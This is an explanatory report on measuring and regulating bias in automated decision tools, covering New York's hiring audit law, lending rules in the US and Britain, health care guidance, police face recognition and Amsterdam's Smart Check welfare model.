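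For a tool that gives yes-or-no results, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The scoring rate can be a poor guide to the tool's effect, because few employers interview everyone in the top half. For example, if 100 people from each group apply, an employer might interview only the 20 with the highest scores.

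| | Group A | Group B | Group B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Interviewed | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.92.

Auditors normally have to use *historical data*, meaning records from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributed its own or is using the tool for the first time. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job, although pooling hid most of the disparities in the pymetrics study. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use *test data* instead. The city sets no requirements for test data and doesn't define statistical significance.

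Auditors are not allowed to infer anyone's race or sex. This avoids the errors of guessing race from surname and address, but the calculation leaves out applicants who don't state their race or sex.

An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is meant to avoid unreliable figures, but a percentage is the wrong cut-off for that. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though a few hundred people are often enough to detect a serious disparity.

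The employer must publish the date of the audit, where the data came from, the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also give the date it began using the tool. Local Law 144 itself requires no action if the ratios are low, though other discrimination laws still apply.

Employers must give applicants who live in New York City at least 10 business days' notice before using an AI hiring tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out, but the city's guidance requires only instructions for requesting an accommodation under other laws.

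### Employers that posted nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are weaker evidence about other parts of the job market.

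A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool doesn't meet the definition. Outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

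Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This may be due more to which employers publish than to the tools themselves. In a companion study, people who work for auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it, because a plaintiff could use the ratio in court. The city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate comes to no more than about $550,000 a year, less than a large discrimination case can cost.

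### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, published in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That is far higher than nine in 386, but much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and they were scattered at random, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone.

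Missing group labels make even these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool assessed *n* known members of a group and selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in the range

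s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Both limits assume that every unknown applicant belongs to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. If the tool selected 60 of a group's 100 known members and another 100 applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. If the most-selected group has a rate of 60%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.5.

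On this calculation, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The city could easily narrow the range by making employers publish how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool selected 60 of the 100 unknown applicants in the example, the group's selection rate would have to be between 43% and 75%.

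Some of the audits could not have found bias in any tool. One used test data with scores from a random number generator, which gives ratios close to 1 whatever the tool does. Another used test data with exactly the same selection rate for every group. Only 16% of the reports used test data, but historical data had problems too. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools made by the vendor HireVue appeared to contain results from the same underlying analyses, so an applicant to one of these companies couldn't tell how much of the data came from that company. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job.

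Auditors calculated even the impact ratio inconsistently. The law requires them to divide by the highest rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of audits contained one that was. This was usually because auditors had different interpretations of which groups could serve as the comparison.

### Enforcement

The city's enforcement relies mostly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

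The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These interviews and demonstrations could help with null compliance by showing inspectors how much weight an employer gives a score. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

Even with better enforcement, the audits would not cover age or disability. They measure the tool's output, so they miss any disparity that recruiters add or remove afterwards. They also don't test whether the tool predicts job performance, which was the central question in the Uniform Guidelines.

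The law takes its racial and ethnic categories from EEO-1, the annual workforce report that large companies had to file with the EEOC. The vote that NPR describes ends that requirement. The city can keep using the old categories, but it may need to rewrite the law to say so.

### State laws and the Workday case

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required notice of AI use and prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A law of this kind applies whether or not anyone has done an audit.

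California's Civil Rights Council also applied existing discrimination law to automated tools, in regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The regulations don't require a bias test, but a court can consider whether an employer did one, how good and how recent it was, and what the employer did about the results. A poor test therefore offers little protection in a California lawsuit, although it can satisfy New York's audit law even if the employer ignores the results.

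Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went furthest, covering high-risk systems in employment, lending and several other fields. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it required deployers to carry out impact assessments. In 2026 the state replaced the act with a law that has neither requirement. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but deployers now have less reason to look for disparities before someone complains.

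Most of these duties fall on employers, although vendors build the tools. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California is considering whether a vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 the judge let claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

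### Less discriminatory alternatives in lending

A disparate impact case in lending traditionally has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a policy causes a disparity. The lender then shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another policy, called a *less discriminatory alternative*, would meet the same need with less disparity. Lenders that want to avoid such a case look for these alternatives before they deploy a model.

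In this invented example, a lender tests two models on the same 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 600 | 540 |
| Group B approved | 400 | 460 |
| Group B's impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Defaults among the 1,000 approved | 50 | 50 |

Both models approve 950 people who would repay, so they also turn away equal numbers of people who would have repaid. They are equally accurate, but their mistakes affect different people. Model 1 might rely on the length of an applicant's credit history, which is often short in group B, while Model 2 uses records of rent payments. A lender that tested only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model.

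Lenders can search for alternatives by removing or replacing one input at a time, or by training many versions with different settings. They can also build the disparity into the training itself, so that the computer minimises

prediction error + λ × disparity

where λ is a number the lender chooses. At zero, the result is the ordinary model. Higher values reduce the disparity and usually, at some point, the accuracy. The choice is easy while accuracy stays the same, as in the table. It is much harder if the fairer model would cause five more defaults, and US law has never fixed how much accuracy a lender must give up.

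The comparison is also less certain than it looks in the table. If the lender has been using Model 1, it has no repayment records for the people only Model 2 would approve, which is the problem of selective labels. Outside mortgages, lenders usually calculate the ratio from inferred race. A lender that tries hundreds of models will find some that look fairer by chance, so it should check the model it chooses on fresh records.

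At least 60 applicants in group A would get a loan under Model 1 but not under Model 2. If the lender switches to Model 2, they might argue that it did so because of race, even though neither model uses race as an input. The lender can answer this better if it shows that the two models are equally accurate, since the rejected applicants would then have no stronger claim to a loan than the people who replaced them.

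### The change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The regulation recognised disparate impact for decades, until a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule removed it, effective 21 July 2026.

The bureau's main reason is the wording of the act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The act has no phrase about the effects of a practice, unlike Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court has relied on such phrases when it allowed disparate impact claims. The change also follows an executive order of April 2025 that directed agencies to move away from disparate impact, partly on the ground that it pushes businesses to take race into account.

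Opponents answer that Congress meant the act to cover discriminatory effects as well as intent. When Congress extended the act in 1976, a Senate committee report endorsed an "effects test" borrowed from employment cases, and regulators followed that reading for nearly 50 years. Opponents also object that a test of intent doesn't suit automated lending, because a model can produce a large disparity without anyone intending it. The bureau's argument from the text is serious, and this practical objection doesn't refute it. But the objection does identify a gap in the rule, since the lender in the example could choose Model 1 without a discriminatory motive.

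Lenders remain liable under Regulation B for disparate treatment, which includes deliberately using a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy for race. Mortgage lenders can also still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the act allows them. Private plaintiffs can still argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

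State law matters more for car loans, credit cards and student loans. New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover lending. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student loan company, for $2.5 million over its automated underwriting. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college as an input. A national lender therefore still has a reason to look for alternatives.

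### Credit rules in Britain

British law still includes the test that the US bureau dropped. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits *indirect discrimination*, where a policy puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the lender can't show that the policy is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a fairer model were just as accurate, that would be strong evidence that the original policy was not proportionate.

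The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms, including lenders, to monitor whether some groups of retail customers get worse outcomes than others. The duty covers what happens to customers, so a lender can't meet it by testing the model alone. But it doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or require firms to publish their results, so rejected loan applicants in London have less published information than rejected job applicants in New York, where at least some employers post their figures.

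## Guidance for health care, policing and public benefits

Guidance for health care mostly starts with the data and instruments a tool relies on, whereas Britain's Consumer Duty makes lenders look at what happens to their customers. Much of the health care guidance is voluntary, and the most detailed US requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

| Guidance | Source of bias it addresses | What it asks people to measure | Status in December 2026 |
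|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together recommendations | Datasets that leave groups out or have hidden flaws | Who is in the data, and bias in tools built from it | Voluntary |
| US guidance on pulse oximeters | Instruments that work less well on dark skin | Accuracy in people with different skin tones | 2013 version apparently still stands; replacement in draft |
| US rule on patient care decision tools | Discriminatory use of a tool | Nothing specific | In force |
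| US transparency rule for decision-support software | Tools whose data and testing the buyer can't see | 31 facts about each tool | Ends 28 December |

### Documenting health datasets

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the consultation, and 194 of them voted on 32 draft items over three online rounds and a meeting. The recommendations have two parts, one for people who compile health datasets and one for people who use them. Those who compile a dataset should describe what it contains and where it falls short, and those who use it should look for and reduce biases that could worsen health inequalities.

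A hospital that publishes intensive care records could, for example, state that the oxygen levels in them come from oximeters and that they include very few Native American patients. A developer would then have reason to check the readings against blood samples. Good documentation would not have revealed the wrong target in the hospital tool that predicted costs, because its cost records were accurate.

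A consensus this broad is good evidence that specialists find the recommendations sensible, but someone would still have to test separately whether tools built from well-documented data treat patients more equally.

### Testing oximeters on darker skin

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended since 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with dark skin. It suggested at least two such people, or 15% of the participants if that was more. In a study of ten people, two would meet this minimum but would be far too few to measure a gap in accuracy.

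Many manufacturers seem not to have done even this. In a study reported by Sleep Review, a team led by Johns Hopkins researchers searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, compared with 4.1% before the guidance. This is a rough measure of compliance, since a manufacturer could run a good test and leave it out of the summary, or mention skin colour and test badly. Still, the advice seems to have changed practice only slowly.

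In January 2025 the FDA proposed a replacement, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which calls for much larger studies. Researchers quoted in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* called it "a great step forward" but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences unless the agency refined it. In April 2026 the FDA still marked the document "Not for implementation". It appears not to have issued a final version since, and even a final version would not be binding.

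In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It recommends that manufacturers report how well a device performs in different groups of patients. That would help with unrepresentative training data, but many hospital prediction tools aren't subject to FDA review as devices.

### The US rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the term covers both software and paper triage flowcharts, and it includes tools for deciding who is eligible for care as well as those for assessing a patient's health.

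Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The rule doesn't prescribe a metric or a maximum gap.

A hospital could do all this and still miss a serious bias. The tool that predicted medical costs didn't use race as an input, so a search for tools that use race would not have found it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would need to compare outcomes between groups to find the bias.

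In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the other provisions, which include the section on decision tools, remain in force. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology reported that HHS had made its intentions unclear by changing its priorities, reorganising and removing compliance resources from the web.

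### The end of the AI label

Hospitals have been able to get some of the information they need from software vendors. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. The attributes include who funded the tool's development, its intended patients, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it works. Developers have also had to manage each tool's risks.

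ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, abolishes both requirements in its deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026), which likened the AI information to a nutrition label. The final rule removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the label.

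A large majority of public comments opposed removing the label. Some commenters pointed out that its main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. That objection is strong, because a purchasing committee can use information about training data and validation even if no doctor ever looks at it. The office also argued that the nondiscrimination rule already covers these tools. That makes the loss of the label more serious, because hospitals have to comply with the rule using what vendors tell them.

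Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again whenever the vendor updates the model. Large hospital systems may get them, but small clinics have less bargaining power and may have no one who can evaluate the answers.

Monitoring a tool in use can reveal things that no label would. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the total to 84%, which means they approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These totals don't show whether the AI wrongly delayed requests from some groups more than others, but Medicare could find out by breaking the same records down by patients' race, sex and disability.

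### Rules for police face recognition

British police forces have a legal duty to look for bias in their software. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had not done enough to find out whether its live face recognition system was biased by race or sex. This failure breached the equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect protected groups. The court also found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

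Under national guidance that the College of Policing issued in 2022, forces should set criteria for watchlists and locations, and an officer should review an alert before anyone stops the person. These rules address bias in how police use the software as well as in the software itself. Their effect on bias is hard to judge because the evidence depends on what each force measures and publishes.

Suppose a police force aims for no more than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. It scans 90,000 people from group A and 10,000 from group B, and gets 10 false alerts for A and 80 for B. The overall rate is 0.9 per 1,000, so the force meets its target, although the rate for group B is 8 per 1,000. To reveal this, the force would have to publish false alerts by group, with an estimate of how many people it scanned from each. It should also publish the threshold for an alert.

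Police chiefs knew about the bias in the national database search for more than a year before the public did, even though several bodies could have disclosed it. The Home Office's *Options assessment* lists seven bodies or kinds of body that oversee police face recognition, including the data protection regulator, the police inspectorate and the Forensic Science Regulator, and calls this oversight a "patchwork" that is fragmented and hard to understand.

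### The British changes of 2026

The government opened a consultation on a new legal framework for facial recognition in December 2025. Big Brother Watch (2026), a campaign group, complained that the technology had spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner also wanted new law, and called for a "meaningful regulatory regime" that would put principles such as necessity into practice (Webster, 2026, *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*).

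The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a House of Lords committee in July that police use of face recognition already had a legal basis, but that a stronger framework would make it consistent across the 43 forces. About 18 of them were using live face recognition by then, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026). The committee's chair asked why the government had let the technology expand before settling the law.

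In August the data protection regulator urged police forces to follow its recommendations on data governance (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). The government had promised to respond to the consultation within 12 weeks, but took almost 38. On 4 November the Home Office announced new laws, with safeguards for fair use and a single independent watchdog.

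A watchdog could fix the worst failure in the database case if forces had to send it their test results and it could publish them. It would also need to approve threshold changes, or at least be told about them, since the police chiefs raised their threshold and then lowered it within weeks. For now, forces work under the existing patchwork of rules.

Part of the government's case for the technology is that it helped London's Metropolitan Police make 962 arrests in a year, a figure the Home Office gives in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). The figure is relevant to whether face recognition is useful, but it leaves out people the system wrongly flagged.

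### Student grants in the Netherlands

Dutch courts and regulators have had several chances to consider bias in benefit checks. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that combined government records to look for fraud, because it violated the right to private life. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* notes that the court also saw a risk that SyRI would make biased links based on low income or an immigration background.

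A later case involved DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO used a risk score to choose whose address to check. Students scored higher if they were younger, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents. Ethnicity was not a criterion, but the system selected students with a migration background more often. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria and that the checks were discriminatory. The government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

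An agency in this position needs evidence for each criterion. Its own fraud records may not provide that evidence, because they mostly cover the students it chose to check. DUO could have checked a random sample of students instead. If misuse had turned out to be equally common among vocational and university students, DUO would have had no reason to treat them differently.

Data protection law already requires public bodies to assess the risks of this kind of processing. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require a fundamental rights assessment for high-risk systems.

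Some public bodies have set themselves a stricter test. *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes a municipal model that used no data on nationality, age or health. The municipality stopped developing an improved version because it couldn't rule out that other information, such as language skills, was related to a person's origin. Few models could pass such a test, because almost any fact about a person is related to their origin to some degree. A more useful test, which Amsterdam used, is whether the model wrongly selects people from some groups more often than others.

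### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of the advice that public bodies receive when it tried to build a fair model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave its code and documents to the journalists who produced *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* for Lighthouse Reports. Because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, it ran the journalists' tests on its own data and sent them the totals. By contrast, Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

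Smart Check had several safeguards.

- It used 15 pieces of information about an applicant, none of which was gender or ethnicity.
- It was a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect.
- A flag led to an investigation by a person, never to an automatic rejection.
- The city tested for bias by gender, age, nationality, ethnic background and parenthood.
- A council representing welfare recipients reviewed the plans and identified variables that could lead to discrimination. The developers made changes in response, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.
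- The city tried the model on past applications, without consequences for the applicants, before using it on new ones.

An investigation is a burden even for someone who has done nothing wrong. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems among those it did.

### Which errors to equalise

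These are the results for the original model, before the city tried to correct it.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the *false positive share*, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This measure is also more practical than the false positive rate because the city could calculate it by investigating only the people the model flagged. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people the model did not flag had done nothing wrong.

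However, the false positive share makes the gap look smaller. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, compared with 1.7 times by the false positive rate. The table implies that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigation, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. Even if the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to the Dutch level of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

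These base rates come from labels that the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, that would explain some of the difference between 47% and 60%.

### Bias before and after reweighting

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the city's caseworkers. The caseworkers were biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

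The developers corrected the model by *reweighting* its training data, which means making some examples count more than others. Suppose the data has 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and past investigators labelled 50 of the Western applicants and 70 of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating. To bring both figures to 60, the developers count each labelled Western applicant as 1.2 people (60 divided by 50) and each labelled non-Western applicant as about 0.86 (60 divided by 70). They adjust the weights of the unlabelled applicants in the opposite direction. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to learn proxies for nationality.

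In tests on past data, this correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap in the last row of the table grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

Correcting a bias can narrow several gaps together, even when it can't close them all. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares the process to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias always increases another. But a correction can also widen gaps for groups that nobody was monitoring, so developers should retest the system for every group after any change.

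### A different bias in live use

From June to August 2023, the reweighted model screened every new welfare application in the city. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city also investigated more people, and its investigations were hardly more likely to find a real problem.

The extra investigations are easier to explain. More than half of the training examples were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city investigated anyone with a score above 0.56. If that score meant a 56% chance in data where half the cases needed investigation, it would mean only about a 9% chance in a population where 7% did. This assumes that only the mix of cases changed and that caseworkers had flagged roughly the right number. The city could have reduced the number of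 investigations by raising the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for people unlike those in the training data. Chance may also have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22%. Caseworkers had also wrongly investigated women and Dutch applicants more often, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

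The city couldn't tell whether the model was still fairer than its caseworkers, because the model had replaced them for the whole pilot. If the city had left a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two directly.

### The decision to stop

Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in late November 2023. Openresearch.amsterdam describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen metrics, and says the city council ended the project because it shared welfare recipients' concerns about bias and personal data. But the figures the city gave Lighthouse Reports look considerably worse. Those figures largely agree with the city's internal reports, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

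Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot phase, had believed that promising early results vindicated the team's approach, according to the Pulitzer Center. He saw a chance to make the benefits system more efficient and remove its bias. His hope was reasonable because the caseworkers were also biased.

*L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, by Braun, Geiger and Guo, reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, was shocked to hear that it planned to score every welfare applicant. Better error rates might not satisfy someone who objects to the scoring itself. The welfare recipients' representatives raised a similar concern about the use of personal data, which reweighting could not address.

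The bias tests worked, in that the city found a problem within months and stopped using the model. But the tests on past data had suggested that the model was ready, and real applicants went through unnecessary investigations before the city found the problem. Stopping also left the decisions with caseworkers, who the city had found tended to investigate women wrongly.
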